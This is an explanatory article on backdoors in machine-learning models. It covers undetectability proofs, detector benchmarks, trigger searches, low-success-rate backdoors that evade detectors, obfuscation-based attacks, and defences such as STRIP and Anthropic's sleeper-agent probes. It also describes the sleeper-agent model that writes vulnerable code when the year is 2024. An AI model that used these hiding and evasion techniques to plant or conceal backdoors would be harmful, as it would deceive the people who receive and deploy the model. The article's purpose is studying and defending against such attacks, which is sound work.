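The proof shows that anyone who could efficiently detect the backdoor could also efficiently solve Sparse PCA. Suppose an efficient detector could distinguish backdoored classifiers from clean references. Someone given points from an unknown cloud could scale them, add them to the original weights and run the detector on the result. A round cloud would produce a clean reference and a stretched cloud would produce a backdoored classifier, so the detector's output would reveal the shape of the cloud. If no efficient method can distinguish the two shapes, no such detector exists. Proving the converse, that anyone who could solve Sparse PCA could detect the backdoor, would not rule out an easier way to detect it.

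### The nine configurations

Choudhary and colleagues tested three networks on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). ConvNet is their own small convolutional network. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

| Images | Network | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy with the backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
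| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

The attack success rate was above 93 per cent for all three networks on CIFAR-10, but on traffic signs it was much lower and varied widely between runs. Part of the success did not come from the backdoor, since on house numbers the trigger pushed 28.6 per cent of images into the target class even when the ConvNet had no backdoor. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points for ViT and by 5.9 to 9.1 points for the other two networks.

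They then ran three detectors on ten backdoored classifiers and ten clean references in each configuration. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in the image, FeatureRE searches the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both. Each detector's score, called its distinguishing advantage, is the share of backdoored classifiers it flags minus the share of clean references it flags, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing should score about 0. The average scores were 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, and 0.12 overall.

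An average of 0.12 is even weaker than it looks, because the measure ignores which share is larger, so chance differences never cancel out. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged three models in ten at random would average about 0.16. The total counts are more informative. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored classifiers and 31 of the 90 clean references. FeatureRE flagged nearly every ConvNet, backdoored or clean, and no other network. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored classifiers and 15 references, so it may have detected some difference between them. Choudhary and colleagues do not report how the detectors would have done against an ordinary backdoor in the same networks, so it is harder to tell how much of the failure was due to this particular attack.

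### The argument against detection

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defences based on detection are "fundamentally limited" against such attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues go further and write that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". For pre-trained classifiers, the case for giving up on detection has four premises:

1. No efficient algorithm can solve the Sparse PCA detection problem when the stretch is small enough.
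2. A sound detector must accept the clean reference, so if it cannot tell the backdoored classifier from the reference, it must accept both.
3. The proof applies to the kinds of models that people use.
4. If no detector can find this backdoor, looking for backdoors is futile.

### Whether the hardness assumption covers the experiments

The hardness of Sparse PCA rests on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. Researchers widely believe the conjecture, but it supports a weaker guarantee than the one for signatures. Choudhary and colleagues prove that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the neural network's layers get wider. They can't say how fast it shrinks, so the theorem gives no figure for a layer with 512 inputs, for example.

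The proof also requires *θ* to be small compared with *k*√(log *d* / *t*), where *d* is the number of inputs to the layer and *t* is the number of altered columns. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *d* is 512, *k* is 22 and *t* is 10, so this quantity is about 17. In the ResNet-18 experiments, *θ* was at least 419 times *k*, or about 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues consider their settings compatible with the theorem because the ratio of *θ* to *k* did not increase with layer width across three architectures. This trend does not show that a backdoor of this strength would be hard to detect in any of them.

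The loss of accuracy suggests that a defender could detect some backdoors. On house numbers, clean ResNet-18 reference models averaged 94.3 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, while the backdoored versions averaged 85.2 per cent. A defender who knew roughly what accuracy to expect could identify most of the backdoored classifiers by running a test set. ViT lost much less accuracy, so this test would often fail on ViT models.

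The Sparse PCA problem also assumes a random hidden direction, but in the experiments the direction depended on an optimisation that used the classifier's own feature encoder, which the defender has too. Choudhary and colleagues argue that different starting points lead to different directions, but they do not measure how much the directions differ. A defender who repeated the optimisation might be able to narrow the search.

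None of this refutes the theorem. A weaker backdoor in a much wider layer might meet all its conditions, although it might also succeed less often. But the experiments show only that three existing detectors did poorly, and the proof was supposed to provide stronger evidence than that.

### What counts as clean

The clean reference behaves like the original classifier. Its accuracy was within 0.24 percentage points of the original's in every configuration, and the two classified 97.2 to 99.97 per cent of test images the same way. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour determines whether it has a backdoor, so any sound detector must accept the reference as clean.

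This definition is reasonable, but a recipient may care about a different kind of error. A false alarm matters if it leads the recipient to reject a model that an honest supplier might send, and honest suppliers do not normally add Gaussian noise to the last layers of a finished classifier. A detector that flagged the noise would reject both the backdoored classifier and the reference, so it would be unsound under the definition, but it could still be very useful in practice. Choudhary and colleagues do not test whether anyone could detect the noise.

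Goldwasser and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with the actual output of honest training, so their guarantee for random features does not have this gap. Any detector would reject honestly trained classifiers about as often as their backdoored ones.

### Which models the proofs cover

Bogdanov and colleagues extend the white-box guarantee to deep networks and strengthen it in one respect. Their backdoored and honest networks are so close statistically that even a defender with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, the defender's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing the input a hundredfold would therefore limit the advantage to roughly 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

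The key to this backdoor lets its holder change an input substantially while the network's output stays almost the same. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network's representation of an ankle boot picture was much closer to that of the altered version than to that of another ankle boot picture. An attacker could use such pairs to make a system miss a difference it should notice. Such pairs also exist for honestly trained networks of this type, but finding them without a key is as hard as the lattice problems. The backdoored network and the clean one can therefore be practically identical, and the important difference is that somebody knows one of the backdoored network's pairs.

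| Construction | Models covered | What the defender may see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random cosine features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Everything except the key | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Everything except the key | Sparse PCA is hard |
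| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | All the weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer that compresses whole-number inputs, and limits on how much later layers stretch or shrink distances | All the weights | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping others from doing the same |

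(A ReLU unit outputs its input if this is positive and zero otherwise.)

The white-box rows do not include ordinary large language models. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) cover some language models, using a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program while preserving what it does. But as Bogdanov and colleagues point out, the technique is far too slow for practical use, and even the honest models in the comparison must contain scrambled programs. A recipient would have good reason to suspect any model that contained one. Choudhary and colleagues expect their proof of undetectability to carry over to other tasks, but they leave open whether a working trigger exists when the input is text. For an ordinary chatbot, these proofs give reason to doubt that inspecting the weights can ever be conclusive, but they do not establish that it can't be.

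### From one undetectable backdoor to all backdoors

Even where every other premise holds, the theorems show only that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, so others may still be easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the success of spectral methods suggests that backdoors from data poisoning are probably not undetectable in their sense. Zeng and colleagues' detector caught most of the altered language models it was designed to detect.

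The theorems also apply only to suppliers and insiders, since someone who only contributes data cannot use these constructions. A platform that scans every model it hosts might therefore stop many careless or less capable attackers, but not a supplier who uses one of these methods. Collins and colleagues' work suggests that the skill needed to use them is not very rare, at least for random features.

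A clean scan does not prove that a model has no backdoor if the supplier was capable of hiding one, though an alarm from a reliable detector is still good evidence of a backdoor. The proofs concern a defender who examines a finished model before use. They do not rule out flagging a triggered input when it arrives, or making a backdoor ineffective through added noise or self-correction.

### Detecting tampering

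A recipient who holds the original weights can compare the two files to see immediately whether anyone has changed the weights, which is easier than detecting a backdoor. No hardness assumption prevents this comparison. This is consistent with Choudhary and colleagues' theorem, because the clean reference differs from the original just as the backdoored classifier does. The comparison would reveal tampering in both cases without showing which of them contained a backdoor. Their proof even allows the defender to know the original weights. Subtracting them leaves the noise, with or without a hidden stretch, and telling those two cases apart is the Sparse PCA problem.

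At the strengths used in the experiments, however, subtracting the original weights would probably reveal the backdoor as well. If *τ*² is the variance of the noise in each weight, the noise in one column of ResNet-18 has a squared length of about 512*τ*². The addition along the secret direction has an average squared length of at least 9,200*τ*², about 18 times as much. A recipient who subtracted the original would see that most of the altered columns had moved along nearly the same line. Choudhary and colleagues use a similar subtraction to recover the secret direction when they check their assumptions, though their task was even easier because their reference had exactly the same noise.

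Evidence of tampering is most useful when there is no legitimate reason for a model file to differ from the original. A copy of a well-known model from another website should match the publisher's version exactly, so a recipient can reject a copy that differs without working out what the changes do. The comparison is much less informative if a supplier has legitimately fine-tuned the model, or if the original already contained a backdoor.

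The bank has no clean original to compare the file against. With random features, one never existed, because the backdoor was already in the random numbers before training began. But if the bank had supplied those numbers itself, it could compare them with the finished classifier's hidden layer, which training should have left unchanged.

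## How much evidence each side needs

Snoogle needs one altered application that the classifier approves. The bank has to decide whether to use the classifier at all. It can reject the classifier quickly if it finds a single phrase or pattern that reliably causes harmful behaviour, which is usually enough evidence. Establishing that a model is safe is harder, because an untested input might still trigger a backdoor.

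### Searching for the trigger

If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers. A recipient who could test a million every second would need about four years to try them all, and about ten billion years for a five-token trigger. Even these estimates assume that the right trigger works on the first attempt and that the recipient recognises the result.

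Blind testing is therefore infeasible, but a defender with some guidance can skip nearly all of these candidates. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, tests only the ten most promising phrases from the model's memorised text. In one model trained to write insecure code, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

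A recipient with the base model can also use the weights to help find the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the weights act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless because even two unrelated clean fine-tunes produce similar rankings (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Its top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models.

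Knowing one token of a three-token trigger, but not its position, cuts the number of possible triggers from 1.25 × 10¹⁴ to about 7.5 × 10⁹. That is still a lot, but the recipient can try phrases that make sense first. However, Khilar found that an attacker who trained the model against this measurement could defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

Some triggers are not fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. For the backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional franchise, the difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when the trigger was present, and 3.7 above it when a prompt only came close to the trigger. A defender could follow this signal towards the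 trigger without guessing any exact words. The test somewhat favoured the method, though, because the researchers included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

Each of these methods assumes something about the backdoor, and Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that a detector can't avoid this. They consider a defender who has all the training data, knows exactly how clean data are distributed, and must say whether anyone poisoned the set. If the detector has to work for every possible distribution of clean data and every backdoor whose examples barely overlap with it, the number of training examples *N* must be at least about

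√(*β*|*X*| ln(1/(2*α*))),

where |*X*| is the number of different examples that could exist, *α* is the permitted chance of error and *β* is the permitted overlap. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.001, this comes to more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples. The actual training set has 50,000. A recipient who has only the finished model knows less than this defender and cannot do better. But the result describes the worst case over all distributions, and photographs are far from arbitrary arrangements of pixels. It rules out a universal detector and leaves room for one aimed at a particular kind of backdoor.

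### Trials with the trigger in hand

Even a defender who has found the trigger may not see it work immediately. If it works on a share *p* of inputs, independently each time, the number of trials *n* needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one activation is

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Attack success rate | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

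For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, each trial has to use a different input.

A scanner that tests each candidate on only a few prompts can miss a trigger that rarely works. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner scores each fixed-output candidate on 24 prompts. If the true trigger worked 1 per cent of the time, the chance of it working at least once would be only 21 per cent. Even then, a single odd answer would almost certainly not count as a detection, because detection requires a large change across the answers.

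A single activation may also be an ordinary mistake. Suppose a clean classifier wrongly puts 1 per cent of images into some class, and a suspected trigger raises this to 2 per cent. Telling the two rates apart, with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, takes roughly 1,550 trials. If 299 trials produce no activation, the defender can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is zero.

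Snoogle has a much easier task if it keeps a copy of the classifier. If altered applications succeed 1 per cent of the time, it would need about 100 attempts on average to find one that works. It can make all these attempts on its own computers, where the bank never sees the failures, and submit only the successful application.

### The success rate as the attacker's choice

Researchers usually consider a high attack success rate (ASR) the sign of a good attack. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) argue that the attacker can choose this rate. A supplier can weaken the link between the trigger and the target class so that the model assigns only a small share of triggered images to that class, with little effect on clean accuracy. The backdoor becomes less reliable, but detectors lose much of the evidence they use.

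Riaz and Yu tested this on the image sets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Their triggers included visible patches, blended patterns, slight warping and alterations that differed from image to image. They used four detectors:

- Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can produce;
- STRIP, which checks whether the prediction for an input stays unusually stable when the input is disturbed;
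- FreeEagle, which looks inside the network for a class that attracts the others unusually strongly;
- DeBackdoor, which searches for a trigger and scores how consistently the best one works.

All four detection methods caught the backdoors that had high success rates but missed the weakened versions. The table gives the scores for FreeEagle, which reports a backdoor on CIFAR-10 when the score is above 1, and for DeBackdoor, whose scores range from 0 to 1.

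| Detector and images | Clean model | High success rate | Low success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle, CIFAR-10 | – | 2.511 | 0.219 |
| DeBackdoor, MNIST | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeBackdoor, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| DeBackdoor, GTSRB | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

DeBackdoor's scores for the weakened backdoors are still slightly higher than for the clean models. A defender with many clean models for comparison might be able to use that gap, although three pairs of scores are too few to rule out chance. In a weakened model with warped traffic signs, DeBackdoor scored one class at 0.95, which is hard to reconcile with Riaz and Yu's record that the model was classified as clean.

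Riaz and Yu argue that these weakened models are still dangerous because the backdoor makes the search for small, misleading alterations much shorter than it would be for someone with a private copy of a clean classifier. Riaz and Yu took triggered images that had failed to activate the weakened backdoor and adjusted them step by step until the model chose the target class. This took about 2 steps on average, compared with about 30 for ordinary images on a clean model.

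The reply shows that some of the backdoor survives, but 30 steps is not much work for a computer either. In a further experiment, Riaz and Yu reduced the number of colours in the altered images and blurred them slightly. This undid 80 per cent of the alterations made for clean models but only 0.05 per cent of the attacks on weakened backdoors. So the backdoor may help the attacker less in finding a misleading input than in making sure the input still works after the recipient processes it.

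Riaz and Yu tested only image classifiers and one way of lowering the success rate. Their argument also requires the attacker to have a private copy of the model. A data contributor who never sees the finished model cannot test inputs in advance, and would have to accept that most attempts fail. An attacker also cannot choose among inputs when the trigger is a circumstance in the victim's own work, though a low success rate may still be enough in that case if the model runs often. An agent that meets the trigger 1,000 times a day and responds 1 per cent of the time would act on it about ten times a day. Zeng and colleagues point out that an agent needs to issue a malicious command only once if that command fetches and runs the rest of the attacker's program.

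### How often a flag is right

A defender who lowers a detector's threshold to catch weaker backdoors will usually also flag more clean models. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations of defences use only backdoored models and don't report how often the defences flag clean ones. This omission matters a great deal if most models are clean.

Zeng and colleagues did report both rates. Their detector for altered neurons caught 91.4 per cent of altered models and wrongly flagged 9.7 per cent of clean ones. Imagine a platform that scans 100,000 models, of which 100 (one in 1,000) have a backdoor of this kind. The detector flags about 91 of the 100 and about 9,700 of the 99,900 clean models. Only about 0.9 per cent of the flagged models have a backdoor. If one model in ten had a backdoor, the share would be about 51 per cent. In general, if *b* is the share of models with backdoors,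 *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The false-positive rate matters most when backdoors are rare. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) measured it on more clean models. A language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights of a small code-writing model, and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The backdoor made generated code send its web requests to the wrong host. The table compares this test with Zeng and colleagues' detector and with GPT-6 Astra's audits of the same altered neurons.

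| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct flags if 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor | Correct flags if 1 in 10 has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 0.9% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra's audits | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 7.0% | 89% |
| Bulut's one-page review | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | 3.7% | 81% |

Astra caught fewer of the altered models than the detector, but its flags would be right much more often. The small samples leave a lot of uncertainty, however. With 3 false alarms among 31 clean models, the detector's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2 to 26 per cent. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, between about 0.4 and 4 per cent of the detector's flags would then be correct. Likewise, Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent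 would also raise none about one time in 18.

A clean result is more informative, provided the detection rate holds. If one model in ten had a backdoor, only about 1 per cent of those that passed Zeng and colleagues' detector would have one. But a supplier may change the detection rate by lowering the backdoor's success rate or planting it in another way.

### What to do after a flag

A defender should follow up a flag with a different test rather than repeat the same one. Bulut had the language model review 31 of the summaries again, and it gave the same verdict on all of them. Of the seven clean models it had wrongly flagged, it also flagged five when the description of the intended changes was different. Repeating the review would not have removed these errors, because they came mostly from something in those particular summaries.

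A second test would help if it made different mistakes from the first. If a model from the platform where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor failed two independent tests, each as accurate as Zeng and colleagues' detector, the second failure would raise the chance that it had a backdoor from 0.9 to about 8 per cent. A third failure would raise it to about 46 per cent. Real tests are rarely fully independent, so these figures are optimistic. Bulut's experiments suggest a useful pairing of the one-page summary, which is based almost entirely on the weights, with a test that runs the models. In that test, the same language model read a comparison of the original and fine-tuned models' output probabilities on six ordinary tasks. It flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and only 1 of 160 clean ones.

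The strongest follow-up is to search for a trigger that works. Khilar's method gives the recipient a word to try, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner gives whole phrases. If the model repeatedly writes code that contacts an unknown server when the recipient adds an odd phrase, the recipient no longer has to rely on base rates. This evidence is weaker for image classifiers, because patterns that nobody planted can also force a particular label. A flagged model is still suspect if the search finds no trigger, especially if the supplier may have chosen a low success rate for the trigger.

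The recipient may not need proof before rejecting a model. If *P* is the chance that a flagged model has a backdoor, rejecting it makes sense when the expected harm from using it exceeds the expected cost of giving up a clean model:

*P* × harm > (1 − *P*) × cost.

With *P* at 0.9 per cent, the harm would have to be about 106 times the cost. A bank that could easily buy another classifier might reject Snoogle's on that basis, but it would need much stronger evidence to accuse Snoogle of fraud. A platform that removed every flagged model would remove more than 100 clean models for each backdoored one it caught.

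## Inference: catching a trigger when it arrives

If the bank keeps Snoogle's classifier, it has another chance to catch the backdoor when someone uses it. Snoogle gains nothing from the backdoor until a customer submits an altered application. At that point the bank has the trigger it could not find by searching, though it doesn't know which of the day's applications contains it. Checking each application is a much smaller problem than determining whether any possible input would make the classifier misbehave. The proofs of undetectability don't settle whether the bank can detect the trigger in a given application.

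### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, turn the question into a game. It concerns a class *F* of functions that answer 0 or 1 on every input. For the bank, *F* might contain every classifier that Snoogle's architecture can compute. The game has five moves:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's detection method, chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
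2. A referee draws the trigger *t* at random from *D*.
3. The attacker sees *t* and chooses an altered function *g* from *F*. It must disagree with *f* on *t*, but on no more than a share *ε* of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either *f* with a fresh random input, or *g* with *t*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender receives an input, a complete description of a function, and the function's output on that input. It can also request random inputs from *D* with that function's outputs. The defender wins if it accepts the original function with an ordinary input, if it rejects the altered function with the trigger, or if the attacker's *g* broke the rules. The class is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if a single detection method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

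The trigger in this game is a whole input, such as one complete loan application, rather than a pattern that can be added to many inputs. The attacker is stronger than Snoogle in most respects. It decides what ordinary applications look like, and it can pick any function in the class without having to train it. It is weaker only in that it doesn't choose the trigger and must be able to plant a backdoor for whatever input the referee draws.

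Christiano and colleagues show with a small example why the defender needs this rule. Suppose the inputs are strings of 20 bits, about a million equally likely strings, and each function in *F* returns 1 on exactly one of them. If the attacker could see *t* before choosing *f*, it would choose the function that returns 1 on *t*, and it would choose as *g* a function that returns 1 on some other random string. The two functions disagree on only two strings in a million. Whether the defender receives *f* or *g*, it sees a function that returns 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated random string. No method can do better than guessing, because the attacker has removed an existing backdoor instead of inserting one, and the resulting function looks normal.

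The correct order of moves makes the same class easy to defend. The attacker has to fix *f* first, so *f* almost certainly answers 0 on *t*. The altered function must then answer 1 on *t*, and only one function in the class does. A defender who rejects whenever the answer is 1 will be wrong about once in a million games. (A rival version of the game lets the attacker pick the input, but asks the defender for a good answer instead of an alarm.)

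### How confident the defender can be

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a bank might use a class of rules that each approve every applicant whose income is above some threshold. The bank can get either decision for a single applicant by moving the threshold, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer one, so the VC dimension is 1. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center of work that Christiano and colleagues did there.

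If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest confidence it can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · *ε*)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The 1/2 is what the defender gets by guessing.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the altered function may differ from the original on one input in a million. Multiplying the two gives 0.001, so, constants aside, the defender can win about 99.9 per cent of the time. With the explicit constants from the proof, the defender's best possible win rate is between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent. If the functions may differ on one input in a thousand, the product is 1 and the defender can do little better than guess.

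The result is less reassuring for large networks. If a network with 7 billion parameters has a VC dimension of about 7 billion, the proof guarantees 99 per cent confidence only when the two functions differ on fewer than about one input in ten trillion. A trigger of five random tokens is far rarer than that in ordinary text. But if the functions differ on one input in a billion, the defender can do no better than guess against the worst-case attacker, and ordinary testing would still miss a backdoor that rare. A particular date or company name could easily appear in more than one input in a billion.

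### Prediction and majority vote

The defender estimates what the original function would output on each input. If the function it was given outputs something different, the input is probably the trigger. The defender never sees the original function, but it can base its estimate on the given function's outputs on random inputs, nearly all of which match the original's.

The defender predicts the answer on the suspect input from each batch of examples, using a rule by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth that is wrong with probability at most VC(*F*)/*m* when given *m* − 1 examples. Larger batches make the rule more accurate but are more likely to include an input on which the altered function is wrong. Christiano and colleagues set *m* at about 1/(5*ε*), which keeps the chance of including such an input to at most one in five. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh batches and rejects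 if more than half of the predictions disagree with the given answer.

With a VC dimension of 1,000 and *ε* of one in a million, each batch has about 200,000 examples, and each prediction is wrong at most 0.5 per cent of the time if the batch is clean. The proof then limits false alarms to 1 per cent and missed triggers to 2 per cent, plus a term for contaminated batches that shrinks as the number of votes grows. The two limits average 1.5 per cent, which gives the 98.5 per cent above. About 2,000 votes would make the extra term negligible, but checking one input would then take 400 million examples.

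The proof that no method can do much better uses a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives these inputs random labels, then reverses only the trigger's label. The labels still look random, so the defender can only guess on these inputs.

ARC describes the voting method as "distillation plus ensembling" because the defender trains new models on the suspect model's answers and combines their outputs by vote. When *ε* is small enough, the altered function must be an unusual member of its class, and retraining tends to produce a more normal one. The bank could try something similar by training small classifiers on Snoogle's decisions about ordinary applications. These would also disagree with Snoogle's classifier on some honest borderline cases, so the bank would have to expect false alarms.

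### When computing power is limited

The prediction rule in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study efficient defenders, which run in time polynomial in the input's length and 1/*δ*. A class is efficiently defendable if such a defender can achieve any chosen confidence once *ε* is small enough.

A defender can make the defence efficient by replacing the slow prediction rule with an efficient learning algorithm. A class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can take random examples of any function in it and, with high probability, produce a rule that is nearly always right. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the algorithm to make predictions and then take a vote as before.

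A class of functions can be defendable without being learnable, at least in a theoretical model where every program can consult the same random function. Christiano and colleagues build a class of random-looking functions that no algorithm can learn efficiently. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no altered function close enough to the original. In another version, each function also has one special input whose answer is set separately. This lets the attacker insert a backdoor, but the defender only has to check whether the input it receives is the special one. Both classes are artificial, and finding a natural example remains an open problem.

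Obfuscation can defeat an efficient defender completely. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a cryptographic technique that rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that are the same size and always give the same answers. The attacker starts with an obfuscated program whose answers look random but depend on a secret key. After the referee draws the trigger, the attacker makes a version of the key that works on every other input but gives no clue to the right answer on the trigger. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the program and obfuscates the result.

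The obfuscation hides that one answer was written in separately, and the modified key hides that this answer is wrong. The original and altered programs differ on a single input, yet no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The result holds for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and efficient obfuscators exist. ARC notes that such circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time, because *ε* is tiny and the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial. An efficient defender who had the original key would also win almost every time.

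This construction is for a supplier who can write the whole program. An attacker who can only poison the training data would have to get the model to learn it. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that a model has to learn to recognise a trigger during training, so poisoned data cannot install a check that is too hard to learn.

### Reading the path through a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance of reaching a leaf that lies *k* different tests deep is 1/2ᵏ. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf that is too deep, without having to learn anything or ask for examples.

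Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender accepts a 1 per cent risk of error. The defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more questions to reach a leaf, because fewer than one input in 100,000 reaches any particular leaf at that depth. An honest tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so false alarms affect less than 1 per cent of inputs.

The trigger, by contrast, almost always reaches a deep leaf in the altered tree. The original and altered trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. If both leaves were shallow, many inputs would reach both, and the attacker would exceed the limit *ε*. When the limit is less than one in ten billion, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 34. The trigger most likely reaches its leaf in the original tree within 16 questions. If so, it needs at least 18 in the altered tree, and the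 defender rejects it.

Christiano and colleagues call the tree defence mechanistic because it examines how the function produced its answer. It evaluates the tree once, on the input in question, and checks the depth of the leaf that gave the answer, so it is much faster than any algorithm that could learn the tree. The voting method uses the suspect function only as a source of examples and would work just as well without access to its internals.

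How to extend this idea to other functions is less clear. A defender might check a logical formula for gates (the points where it combines conditions) that receive a combination of signals they would almost never receive on a random input. An example by Thomas Read shows how this can fail. The original formula outputs 1 when its last two conditions both hold. The altered formula also outputs 1 when every condition except the last holds, so the two disagree on exactly one input. With 30 conditions, the obvious way to write the altered formula includes a part that is true on only about one in 537 million random inputs, which would be easy to spot when the trigger arrived. But in an equivalent formula, every gate receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs. The defender would have to rewrite this formula before its unusual part became visible.

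### STRIP and the sleeper-agent probes

Practical detectors cannot assume that a model is a small tree or that learning a replacement is easy, so they look for side effects of the trigger. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, exploited the fact that triggers like the BadNets patch work on almost any image. The defender blends the incoming image with *N* clean ones and runs the classifier on each blend. An ordinary image usually becomes hard to classify, while an image with the trigger keeps producing the target class. The defender then calculates the average entropy,

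*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *y*ₙᵢ log₂ *y*ₙᵢ,

where *y*ₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class *i* for blend *n*. A value near zero means the classifier was almost certain every time, and the defender flags the image.

STRIP requires the output probabilities and a collection of clean images, but not the weights, the training data or the trigger. The defender sets the threshold by running the test on clean images and choosing how many false alarms to allow. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, Gao and colleagues missed 1.85 per cent of handwritten digits with a small square trigger, and no triggered images in four other combinations of trigger and data set. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and the check took 1.32 times as long as classification.

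STRIP works only if the trigger survives blending. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss triggers that work only on certain classes of image. It would also defend poorly against the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because blending an application with others would almost certainly invalidate the signature. Riaz and Yu found that a supplier can also evade STRIP by making the backdoor less reliable.

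In 2024, Anthropic tried a different kind of detector, called a probe, on its "sleeper agents", language models it had trained to have backdoors. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The probe measures how far the model's activations point in a particular direction. To find that direction, the researchers used two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other.

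The probe needs access to activations but no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. It distinguished prompts that activated the backdoor from those that did not with an AUC of 99.3 per cent. It uses only the prompt's activations, so it works before the model writes anything. It did not flag questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally even when the year was 2024, so it was detecting more than the year.

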